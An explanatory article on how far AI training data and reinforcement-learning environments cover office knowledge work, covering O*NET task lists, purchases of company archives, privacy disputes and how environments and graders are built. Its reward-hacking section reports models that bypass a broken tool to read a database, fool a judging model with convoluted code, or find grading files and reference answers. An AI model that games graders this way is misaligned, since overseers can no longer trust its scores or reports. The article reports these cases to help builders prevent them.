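# Can training data cover most knowledge work?

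## What does it mean for training data to cover a task?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from a very large body of existing text and from practice tasks that developers build for them to attempt and be scored on. Knowledge work is paid work that people can do largely on a computer and whose inputs and outputs are mainly information, such as bookkeeping, market research or drafting contracts. It divides into domains, such as tax preparation and contract law, each with its own tools, knowledge and standards. How much of this work AI can take on depends partly on coverage, which is the share of tasks that a model can do reliably because its training included them or tasks close enough for the skill to carry over.

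Reconciling invoices is an ordinary office task. When a company orders forty chairs, the supplier sends a delivery and an invoice, and the warehouse records what arrived. Before anyone pays, a clerk compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice line by line, which accountants call a three-way match. If the invoice charges for forty chairs but the warehouse counted thirty-eight, the clerk holds the invoice and asks why. The clerk repeats this check across the company's invoices, using accounting software and following the company's own rules about which differences are small enough to accept.

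### Learning from text

Pretraining is the first stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of internal numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by reducing −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. Raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.9 cuts this quantity from about 3.0 to about 0.1.

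Suppose a bookkeeping manual in the training text contains the sentence "If the quantity billed exceeds the quantity received, place the invoice on hold." A model trained on little accounting text will spread its probability for the last word across many options, such as "file", "record" and "hold". To predict "hold" with confidence, here and in thousands of similar passages, it has to learn something about how purchasing works. No one designs a lesson on invoices, so the model learns about them only to the extent that people have written about them and the text has reached the training set.

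That set is huge. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 puts the text at more than ten trillion tokens, including some data from later training. The text includes computer code, mathematical data, prose in several languages and synthetic text, meaning text generated by software. For another model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. These categories are too broad to show how much of the material concerns accounts payable.

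### Learning from practice

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a pretrained model further by having it practice tasks. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, describe how this works. The model receives a task and a set of actions it can take, then makes an attempt, called a rollout. A grader, which may be a test, a program or another model, scores the attempt. The training software then adjusts the weights to make whatever the model did in its high-scoring attempts more likely.

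Some common RL methods compare several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model processes one batch of invoices eight times, getting everything right twice (score 1) and failing six times (score 0). The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. In the simplest version of the method, these differences determine how strongly the update favours or discourages the steps in each attempt. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model completes successfully at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. So RL needs a model that already has some grasp of the work, and most of that comes from pretraining.

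An environment is the setting in which the model practises. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, define it by three things: the states it can be in, the actions open to the model, and a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action. A task adds a starting point, a way of scoring and a point at which the attempt ends. One environment can therefore hold many tasks, and a copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds. The industry uses the term loosely, and some developers call each task a separate environment.

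In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an environment very close to the invoice example. They use it to test finished models, but developers can also use this kind of set-up for training. The model works in a synthetic finance system that contains six supplier invoices, the purchase orders, the goods receipts and a ledger, and it can act only through a fixed set of tools. It has to list every discrepancy, post only the fully matching invoices to the ledger, and submit a report. An attempt passes if the posted invoices are exactly the matching ones and the reported discrepancies are exactly the real ones, regardless of the model's closing message.

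Other parts of the job, such as the letter asking the supplier about the two missing chairs, have no single right answer. For these, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *Skill2Env* (AllSpark Team, 2026) describes a system for generating training tasks in which the score is the weighted sum *r* = Σ *w*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ is the score from 0 to 1 on criterion *i* and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to one. If correct figures have a weight of 0.6 and a clear letter 0.4, an attempt with perfect figures and a letter scored at 0.5 gets 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A program can check the figures, while a language model judges the letter.

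Developers run many such environments together. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report by the chip company Nvidia on its language models, describes an RL stage that sends attempts from each environment to the checking program or scoring model for that environment. Nvidia built a separate environment for financial work, with tools for searching company filings and retrieving evidence from them.

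### Counting the work

Measuring coverage requires a list of the tasks that make up knowledge work. Researchers usually take theirs from the O*NET database, which the US Department of Labor sponsors. The current release, O*NET 31.0, has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements, along with ratings of the tasks' importance and frequency. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review for the centre that develops the database, found that 16 of the 19 core studies it examined on AI's effect on work used O*NET data.

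The statements are short. O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* uses 28 of them to describe an occupation of 1.6 million people, and a single one covers the whole chair example: "Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information." The same page lists accounting packages such as QuickBooks and SAP separately, without connecting them to particular tasks.

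The O*NET line omits much of what makes the task difficult. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) catalogues business software agents, including one for invoice matching that has to weigh tolerances, limits, earlier invoices and customer-specific logic. A clerk must also notice when the software has not done what it was told. In one version of the tasks by Zhu and colleagues, the first attempt to post an invoice returns only the word "submitted", and the model has to check the ledger to find out whether the posting took effect. Across twelve tasks with such ambiguous replies, fifteen models completed 14 of 180 runs in which the operation had not gone through. They completed 70 of 180 with ordinary replies, a situation the O*NET wording does not distinguish from the ambiguous one.

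The same task description can also refer to quite different work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) gives the example of "Prepare reports", which for a statistical assistant means formatting tables of numbers and for a chief sustainability officer means weighing qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties. Putka and colleagues add that a job may be more than the sum of its tasks, because tasks depend on one another and workers do useful things that no task list records. They suspect that research built on task lists has overstated how much of a job AI can automate. In September 2026, O*NET announced a plan to add some context by expanding its description of working conditions from 57 elements to 81, with remote work and digital collaboration among the additions.

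Researchers who want to test a model on O*NET task statements have to fill in the missing details themselves. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used the language model GPT-5 to write six concrete instances of each selected task, each with all the information needed to solve it. This makes for a fair test of skill, but real tasks seldom come with everything needed to do them. An invoice, for example, seldom arrives with the policy on exceptions. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) instead started from existing AI tests and matched them to O*NET categories. It found that tests often state a task without the activities needed to complete it.

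Even the number of knowledge-work tasks is unsettled. Many studies begin with 17,951 statements instead of the full list because, as *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) explains, the rest lack a valid importance rating. The larger differences come from deciding what counts as computer work:

| Study | Which tasks it keeps | Tasks left | Share of starting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) | Computer-based occupation and task, done more than monthly | 2,131 | 11% |
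| *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) | Computer-based occupation and task, without the monthly condition | 10,131 | 54% |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Any task that needs no substantial physical work | 10,608 | 59% |

All three used language models to sort the tasks, and the sorting has errors. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* reports that its sorting sometimes left out nursing and teaching occupations. The shares also count statements, not hours or wages, so a yearly chore counts as much as a daily one.

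### Three senses of coverage

Now suppose that everyone agrees on the list. A claim that training covers invoice matching can still mean three things.

The strictest kind of coverage is **direct coverage**: the task itself was in the training data. Nvidia aimed for something close to this in its finance environment. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the environment gives the model the same tools in training as in the evaluation, to avoid a mismatch between them. Taken literally, though, direct coverage includes almost no office work, since no model has practised on next month's invoices at a particular firm. How much it includes depends on how much a task may change and still count as the same task. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a model had to reconcile customer records, bank records and invoices. When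 the records were in three files that it could open directly, the model made three tool calls and scored 0.98. In a second version, the reconciliation was the same, but the model had to reach the records through a series of lookups, exports and index repairs. It made 171 tool calls, reached its limit of 50 turns while still gathering evidence, and scored zero. An O*NET statement would describe both versions in the same words. This is only one model on one deliberately awkward task, and a higher limit might have helped.

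**Coverage by transfer** is a looser sense, in which the training data included a similar task and the skill carries over. A model that has learned to match invoices in one accounting package may be able to do so in another, or may get better at checking insurance claims. Transfer can also be negative, when training on one task makes a model worse at another, which Luo and colleagues call interference. How far skills carry over is an empirical question, and seems to vary by subject. One founder told Barber and Denain that training on mathematics carries over less well than other kinds.

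The loosest sense is **coverage from instructions**. The model has had no practice on the task or anything much like it, but it can work out what to do from directions or examples given at the time of use, without any change to its weights. For the chairs, the company might supply a page stating that differences under 2% can pass and that the purchasing manager approves the rest. Developers now package such directions, often with scripts and templates, as "skills", and *Skill2Env* downloaded more than 47,000 of them from a single public library. This sort of coverage works only where someone has written the directions down and the model follows them reliably. Zhu and colleagues have some evidence on how reliably models follow directions. They ran 24 tasks on fifteen models, once with the right information from the start and once with an explicit correction along the way. In 52 of the 360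 pairs of runs, the model succeeded with the right information from the start but failed with the correction. In 20, the reverse happened. They ran each version only once, so some of these differences are due to chance.

An estimate of coverage can change several times over depending on which sense of "cover" it uses. Suppose a developer has built training environments for three of the 28 bookkeeping statements: matching invoices, reconciling bank records, and preparing purchase orders and expense reports. Direct coverage is then 3 out of 28, or 11%. If the skills carry over to six more statements that also involve comparing or totalling records, such as preparing trial balances, coverage rises to 32%. If written procedures are enough for another six, among them coding documents "according to company procedures", it reaches 54%. These numbers are invented, but the training data is the same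 in all three cases. Anyone making a real estimate must also decide whether to measure what training covers today or what it could cover, which is the question Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink ask of each O*NET task.

Researchers and developers disagree about how much of the gap between 11% and 54% can be closed only with new data. Some expect each domain to require its own practice tasks, built largely from real workplace material, because the rules and exceptions that make the work hard differ between fields and often between firms. If they are right, progress depends on how fast people can build training environments, which Barber and Denain report is already a key bottleneck. Others expect that a model with broad enough training will carry its skills into domains it has never practised, or that better learning algorithms will let it learn a new job from a few examples.

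## How much of knowledge work is recorded in the text that models learn from?

The public internet has plenty of guides to the three-way match that explain why a clerk compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and some include a sample invoice. Records of a real case are much harder to find, because firms produce them every day but almost never publish them. Such a record might include an order for forty chairs, the warehouse's count of thirty-eight, the message to the supplier, the supplier's explanation and the corrected invoice. This is process data, which records the steps someone took to do a piece of work rather than the finished product.

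### Describing and doing

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automated AI research will not quickly lead to superintelligence, partly because the training text for most jobs consists of people explaining the work, discussing it and giving advice about it, without the steps of the work itself. Reed says that learning to predict such text makes a model good at producing more of it, and compares this to training AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, on chess commentary instead of games. As a test, Reed suggests asking a model for strategy advice on Dominion, a card game that people have written about at length online. By Reed's account, Claude writes persuasively about Dominion but is not very good at the game.

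Programming is the main exception. The text of a program is the program itself, so a model that correctly predicts the next line of working code has done part of a programmer's work. A president's biography only describes the work of governing. Reed guesses that without the internet, the same progress in AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. On this view, most other work today is in the position coding would have been in without the internet.

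Reed admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess, and one card game is not much evidence. Reed also softens the claim in the essay's footnotes. In one, Reed concedes that even code is an imperfect record of a programmer's job, which is why excellent coding agents cannot yet simply replace a software engineer. In another, Reed groups some legal, marketing and communications work with coding as areas where an AI company can learn from being its own customer.

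Legal briefs and computer programs are both text, so the medium alone can't explain what sets code apart from legal work. One difference is that a computer can run a program and test it. Another is that programmers publish their process, while law firms do not put the history of a brief online. A public project on GitHub, the code-hosting site, usually includes a history of saved changes, the bug reports that prompted them and the reviewers' objections.

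Descriptions of work are also closer to records of work than the chess comparison implies. Accounting textbooks print worked examples, and spreadsheet forums contain small records of real work, in which someone posts a broken formula and gets back a repaired one with an explanation. Even a bare instruction to place an over-billed invoice on hold gives a model the right action. But such writing seldom shows the order in which a person checked things, or what they did when a rule did not fit.

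### Public documents, private drafts

A good deal of work falls between code and bookkeeping, and its products are public. US securities law makes listed companies file their important contracts, so a model can read thousands of signed agreements, but not the marked-up drafts, the client's instructions or the fallback positions. A model can learn from signed contracts what an indemnity clause looks like, but it has little material that shows when to give one up for a lower price. Fortune (2024) reported that the public internet contains very little of the specialised data needed to train small models for jobs such as drafting particular types of contract. The article was about Human Native, a start-up building a marketplace for licensed data.

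Court files are a better record of the work, because a docket can contain the complaint, a motion, the other side's opposition, the reply and the judge's ruling. A reader can follow each side's moves in order and see the outcome. The docket leaves out the research that led nowhere, the senior lawyer's edits and the advice to settle, and legal privilege keeps much of that secret permanently. Most disputes also end before trial, so the public record contains little about the ordinary case.

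A spreadsheet keeps its formulas, so a reader can see how the figures were calculated, but usually not why the analyst assumed 4% growth or which earlier version the manager rejected. Most workbooks also never leave the firm.

Published accounts preserve the least detail, because they reduce a year of purchasing to a few lines. If the clerk holds the chair invoice and the supplier corrects it, the annual report looks the same as if the supplier had billed for thirty-eight chairs from the start, so the clerk's work is less visible in the public figures when it is done well.

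Internal company email sometimes becomes public. After the energy company Enron collapsed, US regulators published the mailboxes of about 150 of its staff, roughly half a million messages. Researchers have used them for more than two decades, largely because there were so few similar collections.

### How often does something have to appear?

A topic can appear in the training text too rarely for a model to learn it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, accuracy on one set of questions rose from about 25% to above 55% as the count went from ten documents to ten thousand. The team also trained a smaller model with and without the documents relevant to certain questions, because famous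 facts might simply be easier. Removing the documents lowered accuracy on those questions. Accuracy depended less on the count when a model could look up a relevant passage while answering.

Udandarao and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in models that connect images with text. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* covers 34 models and about 4,000 concepts, and performance on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency:

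score ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀ *n*

Here *n* is the number of times the concept occurs in the pretraining data, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. If *b* is 10 points, going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds 10 points, and adding another 10 points takes 9,000 more examples.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu et al., 2025) suggests that the curve is not always smooth. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and varied their share. A model memorised almost none of the biographies when their share was below a critical level, even with long training, but the number memorised rose quickly once the share was above that level. Increasing the size of the model produced a similar jump. This happens because a model has limited capacity, and it lowers its overall prediction error most by using that capacity on common material first. A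 model could therefore learn almost nothing from a trade's small literature, while the next model learned a good deal from it because the developer had raised its share of the training data or trained a larger model.

This evidence concerns facts and concepts more than skills, which may not need such complete coverage in the text. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated which pretraining documents had most influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematics questions they usually did not, but many demonstrated the method with a formula or code, and the same documents tended to help with different questions of the same type. This is some evidence, against Reed, that written procedures are valuable. But the models in these studies are small or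 old by current standards, and none of the experiments involved office work. A purchasing manual leaves out more of what a person needs to know to do the task than a written method for solving linear equations does.

### Buying companies' histories

Developers have started to buy the missing records. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), gives an example of the records they want. An IT ticket records that an employee cannot log in to a website, engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email contains the solution, and GitHub has the change to the code. Together, these records provide a worked example of fixing a fault. The report says developers also want to see how staff handle invoice problems.

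Much of the early supply of internal company data came from failed start-ups. By April 2026 SimpleClosure, a firm that winds companies down, had brought in more than $1 million for almost 100 data sets, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*. Most sold for $10,000 to $100,000 each, with higher prices for data from health or finance companies. An October item in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, reported over 150 deals on SimpleClosure's data platform. One founder received about $25,000 for code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for files and messages from Google, Notion, Figma and Slack.

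Companies that are still in business get offers too. 凤凰网 reported that the data supplier Mercor offered the start-up Warmly up to $300,000 for its internal records eight days after Warmly announced its sale to HubSpot, and that Warmly's founder refused. Pitches that WIRED reviewed ranged from $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to a November item in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In those pitches, brokers trying to close a sale also claimed that AI laboratories had spent more than $45 billion on private data.

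The largest deal on public record is Google's purchase of data from Spirit Airlines, which shut down in May 2026. Google outbid Mercor, paying $10 million for a collection that included about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. The court notice also listed 30 million lines of code and data on revenue, aircraft operations and employee productivity, according to a Gizmodo report quoted by FlowingData. The price comes to less than two cents per email or Teams message, even if the other data is assumed to be worth nothing.

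The size of that archive gives an idea of how much unpublished office text exists. If an email averages 150 tokens and a chat message 20, Spirit's correspondence comes to about 25 billion tokens, or 0.25% of the ten trillion that Anthropic gives as a minimum for Claude Opus 5. Four hundred companies with as much correspondence would match that figure. There is clearly plenty of raw material, though the useful amount is smaller because a lot of it would be automatic notices and quoted replies.

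MIT Technology Review found that no company has released tests comparing training on real company records with the alternatives, according to Newsroom America. Prices for these records therefore reflect what buyers hope for and don't yet show how much models learn from them. Nick Heiner of Surge AI, which buys such data to build practice environments, told the magazine that one firm's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars combined, if the conversations are varied and deep enough.

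### Recording people at work

An archive contains what people sent to each other, but it may not connect a request with the file that answered it. Developers have also gone to individual workers for that connection. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI, through the data firm Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real documents, presentations, spreadsheets, code and other work from past or current jobs, together with the original requests. These pairs are well suited to testing a model or setting it an exercise, but they leave out most of the work done between the request and the finished file.

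Recording the middle of a task requires watching someone do it. OpenAI expects AI systems to train on recordings of professionals' day-to-day work, according to a 2025 report that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite. In April 2026 Meta told US employees that it was installing software to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of work apps and websites. The reason given in the internal memo was that the company's models struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026). Hardly anyone describes these skills, because people pick them up without instruction.

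Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that employees initially could not opt out of Meta's programme and that more than 1,800 signed a petition against it. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration papers and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. In June Meta allowed pauses of up to half an hour. *'We have heard your concerns'* (Hale, 2026) reported that staff could also request a permanent exclusion, though Meta was unlikely to grant every request. Later that month the company suspended the programme after an engineer found that people across Meta could open the collected data, including private conversations. Meta has said that participation would be optional if the programme returned, but has not explained whether it used the data to train any model.

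### Consent and confidentiality

Meta could at least ask the people it recorded. When a company sells its archive, the seller is usually not the person who wrote the messages, and the messages often concern customers or suppliers who have no say in the sale. Spirit's flight attendants' union objected to the Google deal, and 121 members of Congress asked the two companies to halt it. The lawmakers argued that removing names and addresses does not necessarily make a dataset anonymous (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*).

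The objection is hard to answer because the links that make process data useful also help to identify people. To follow the login fault from ticket to repair, a model has to be able to link the engineer in the chat to the person who changed the code. The Spirit agreement therefore required the cleaned data to keep the connections between records. According to *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026), it also let Google choose and pay the firm doing the cleaning. If a consistent pseudonym is attached to years of messages about one person's shifts, colleagues and complaints, someone who knew that person may be able to identify them.

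Google later accepted tighter terms, and a bankruptcy judge approved the sale on 17 November 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, reports that the sale excludes health data, drug and alcohol tests, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records. An independent assessor, chosen together with the union, must review the result, and Google has promised not to re-identify anyone. These protections also make the data less useful for training, because safety and disciplinary files record what went wrong at an airline and how it responded.

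When individual contractors upload files, they are responsible for removing confidential material. OpenAI supplied a tool to help remove private material, but lawyers quoted by Storyboard18 saw a considerable intellectual-property risk in relying on contractors to recognise what is confidential. Someone who has left a firm may not know which figures in an old presentation were secret.

Other limits come from law and from software companies. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Washington state bill that would bar employers from selling workers' communications for AI training, even after de-identification. *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* (McLaughlin and Palazzolo) reports that Slack has stopped other software firms from searching or storing its messages, even when the customer permits it.

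### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Even if a developer had all the emails, files and screen recordings, and everyone's consent, some of the clerk's skill would still be missing. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Skill that people have but cannot put into words is known as tacit knowledge. For example, an experienced clerk may hold an invoice because something about it looks wrong, but be unable to say what.

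Tacit knowledge is missing from manuals almost by definition, but records of work can still contain evidence of it. Few English speakers can state the rule that makes "a big red box" sound right and "a red big box" sound wrong, but language models follow it because they have seen so many people apply it. Similarly, ten thousand invoices, some held and some approved, might contain the pattern behind the clerk's suspicion even though no clerk ever explained it. This is the best reason to pay for records of work instead of more expert advice.

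Training on recorded work only works if the record includes whatever the worker was reacting to. A screen recording shows a clerk putting an invoice on hold, but not the phone call last spring in which the same supplier gave the same excuse. It also misses the three other explanations the clerk dismissed in two seconds, and the invoices that received an extra look and passed. Some of this is not tacit in Polanyi's sense, because the clerk could easily describe the phone call but nobody has asked. Employers can recover that part by getting people to write more down, and The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in ways that AI can harvest. But people who know that a machine is collecting their messages may also become more careful about what they write, which would make the record less accurate.

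Reed's chess example suggests that a model can also acquire skills that nobody has written down through practice. AlphaZero learned chess without commentary or records of human games. DeepMind gave it the rules, and it played against itself millions of times. It could practise this way because chess has fixed rules and a definite result. To practise invoice matching like this, a model needs an office to work in and a way to tell whether it did the job well.

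## How is a training environment for office work built?

A model that practised on a company's live accounting system would pay real suppliers and change real records, and nobody could undo all of that before its next attempt. RL needs thousands of attempts, so developers build copies of office software that they can reset. *Echoverse*, a July 2026 paper from Microsoft Research by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, adds that the owner of a copy can read its database to see exactly what the model changed, while on a live website a second model would have to judge success from screenshots.

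### A pivot table, step by step

Barber and Denain describe an environment that is a copy of Excel, where one task is to make a pivot table showing revenue by region. A pivot table groups the rows of a list and totals each group. Many builders write their own copy of an application, but Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the model for *Spreadsheet-RL* in Microsoft Excel itself, because the free alternatives lack many of its functions. Their model has tools for jobs such as finding a heading, filling a column with a formula or deleting rows, and can run Python code.

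The task needs a starting state, which here is a workbook of raw sales figures. Chi and colleagues took workbooks from ExcelForum, where people post spreadsheets they need help with, and turned 18,855 discussion threads into 5,928 tasks. For each task, a coding agent read the replies, carried out the solution in Excel and saved the finished workbook as the reference answer. Software then discarded workbooks that contained errors. No human expert checked the rest, so some reference answers may be wrong. A copied application allows more variety, because the developer can load any data into it. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built an email program that can open with an empty inbox, a few threads about a deadline or a large backlog. Each starting state supports different tasks.

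The wording of an instruction affects how hard the task is. In *RLAnything* (2026), a model's success rate on a pivot-table task rose from zero to 12.5% when a new version of the instruction named the menu to use and the field to put in the columns. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports a larger effect in a calendar environment. Success was about 90% when instructions gave each calendar's exact identifier and about 40% when they described it in ordinary words. People asking for a meeting rarely quote calendar identifiers, so the easier wording leaves out the work of figuring out which calendar they mean.

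*ToolCUA* (2026) shows part of a rollout on a task that asks for revenue by product and by sales channel. The model adds a sheet, Sheet2, and creates a pivot table there for the products and another at cell A19 for the sales channels. After each action, the spreadsheet program reports whether it worked. In training, many attempts run at the same time, so Chi and colleagues give each one its own folder to keep it from overwriting another attempt's workbook.

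When an attempt ends, their grader opens the workbook in Excel, recalculates it and compares the cells that matter with the same cells in the reference workbook. Numbers may differ slightly, but text must match exactly. The score is 1 if all these cells match and 0 otherwise, so a correct table in the wrong place scores 0. A task such as changing a customer's address leaves no finished document to compare. For tasks like this, *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a grader that copies the database before and after the attempt and lists the rows that differ. A judging model then decides whether these differences match the change the task required.

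Chi and colleagues trained a small model on these scores for 60 rounds, and its success rate on a public spreadsheet test rose from 19.3% to 23.4%. Their headline result is a rise from 12.0% to 23.4%, but 7.3 points of that came from giving the model better tools and working instructions before training.

### Why equal scores teach nothing

Chi and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. The difference is called the attempt's advantage. If all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so training depends on how often a group contains both successes and failures.

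Suppose that each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. All *n* attempts succeed with probability *p*ⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of a mixed group, which contains at least one success and one failure, is

P(mixed) = 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Pass rate *p* | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 47% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
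| 30% or 70% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% | 92% |

At a pass rate of 2%, the model learns nothing from 85% of groups of eight attempts, and the computing power spent on them is wasted. With 64 attempts per group, almost three-quarters of groups are useful. This explains why Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate, which several put at around 2–3%. A task with a pass rate of zero may also be impossible, so one founder would accept such a task only if another person had solved it without seeing the answer.

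Large groups take a lot of computation when each attempt involves dozens of actions. Pandya and colleagues used groups of eight, so they kept only the tasks that their starting model solved once, twice or three times in four attempts. By the formula above, a task with a 2% pass rate has only an 8% chance of being kept, so the model practises mostly on tasks that it can already do fairly often. Partial credit also helps, because failed attempts can then have different scores. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model trained for office work, found that all-or-nothing scores often failed to separate strong models from weak ones.

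At the upper end, one interviewee suggested dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. At that rate, a group of eight attempts still includes both passes and failures 94% of the time, so the reason is presumably that harder tasks make better use of computing power.

A group of attempts can also have mixed scores because the scoring system failed. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a project that trained a model to paint with code, in which an attempt scored zero whenever the scoring system timed out. If this happens to one of eight successful attempts, the average score falls from 1 to 0.875, and the update pushes the model away from that attempt seven times as strongly as it pushes the model towards any of the others. The developer fixed this by leaving such attempts out of the group.

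Faults inside the copied application are harder to spot. Drawing on experience of RL for Google's Gemini models, Auriel W describes a copied customer database that returns out-of-date records when it is busy (*How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*). The model acts sensibly on the old record, gets a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure. Auriel W's rule is that if the environment causes failures in more than 5% of attempts, the developer should repair it before blaming the model.

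### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score from the grader without doing the task as intended. Auriel W gives the example of a customer-support environment that rewards the model for changing tickets from "open" to "resolved". The quickest way to score is to click "resolve" without fixing the customer's problem.

*Occamy-1.0* reports on hacks in an environment for work such as updating customer records and completing finance procedures. Some generated tasks were impossible because they required a broken tool. Their pass rate should have been zero, and the developers should have dropped them. But a model could sometimes bypass the tool and read the service's database directly, which gave the task a low but positive pass rate and made it look like a hard task worth training on. In GRPO, the few attempts that took the shortcut would be the only ones with a positive advantage.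 Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives a lone success in 64 attempts almost eight times the weight of a success in an evenly split group. A single false success therefore does the most damage at the low pass rates that builders ask for.

*Occamy-1.0* reports a later audit of 4,352 attempts that confirmed four hacks, all on the same task. The rate is low, but the audit counted only cases where reviewers could link a specific action to the score. The paper blames faulty tasks and infrastructure more than deliberate deception by the model.

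Judging models can also be fooled. *Gaia2* (2026) describes RL experiments in which a model learned to put increasingly complicated code into its output, which led the judging model to approve wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.

Builders look for such weaknesses by running the grader on work whose quality they already know. In *CUA-Gym*, the grader must give 0 to the untouched starting state and 1 to a correctly finished one. One AI agent prepares both states, and another writes the grader without seeing how the first agent made them. Wang and colleagues separated the jobs because an agent that does both tends to write a grader that checks for the steps the agent took to make the states. They also scan the grader's code for flaws, such as giving credit for a file's existence without checking its contents.

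A grader can pass both of those tests and still accept work that is nearly right. For tasks that change records, *Occamy-1.0* therefore also tests the grader on attempts that are wrong on purpose. These attempts leave out a required update, change the wrong record, make the same change twice or do something the task did not authorise, and the grader must score each of them lower. The grading files are added only after the model has finished, because models had found them during earlier training. Models had also found reference answers on public websites.

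Even a well-tested grader may check only the final result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot tell a clean edit from a destructive series of steps that ends in the same place, so a model that deleted a customer's record and retyped it could score as well as one that just corrected the address. Pandya and colleagues' grader ignores changes beyond those the task requires, so that a model isn't penalised for starring an email while marking it as read, but it could also miss an accidental change to another customer's record. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

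### Tasks written by experts

The most direct way to make more environments is to hire people who know the work. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer-support organisation built by Surge AI, with 23 tools and more than 2,500 entities. Experts wrote the rubrics, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. After one round of training, a model's pass rate on tasks it had not practised rose from 25.37% to 36.76%.

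An expert can include the exceptions that make a job hard, even ones that no manual mentions. But the grader is then only as good as the expert's list of criteria, and someone has to check that list. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them. One researcher worried about how to ensure that contractors had verified their tasks and weren't just having a language model write them. A founder said that the difficulty of adding tasks without lowering their quality limited the company's revenue. Each task also typically costs hundreds of dollars or more, and *Fara-1.5* reports that building accurate copies of complex web applications by hand does not scale to many domains.

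### Rebuilding existing software

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) proposed replication training, a method that needs less expert judgement. Their company, Mechanize, builds RL environments. The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. The grader can run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Nobody has to write a rubric, because the original program's output serves as the right answer, and there is plenty of existing software to copy. They suggest starting with small command-line tools, such as encryption programs, and moving on to websites and professional software. They hope that practice on a large enough variety of these tasks will produce general skill.

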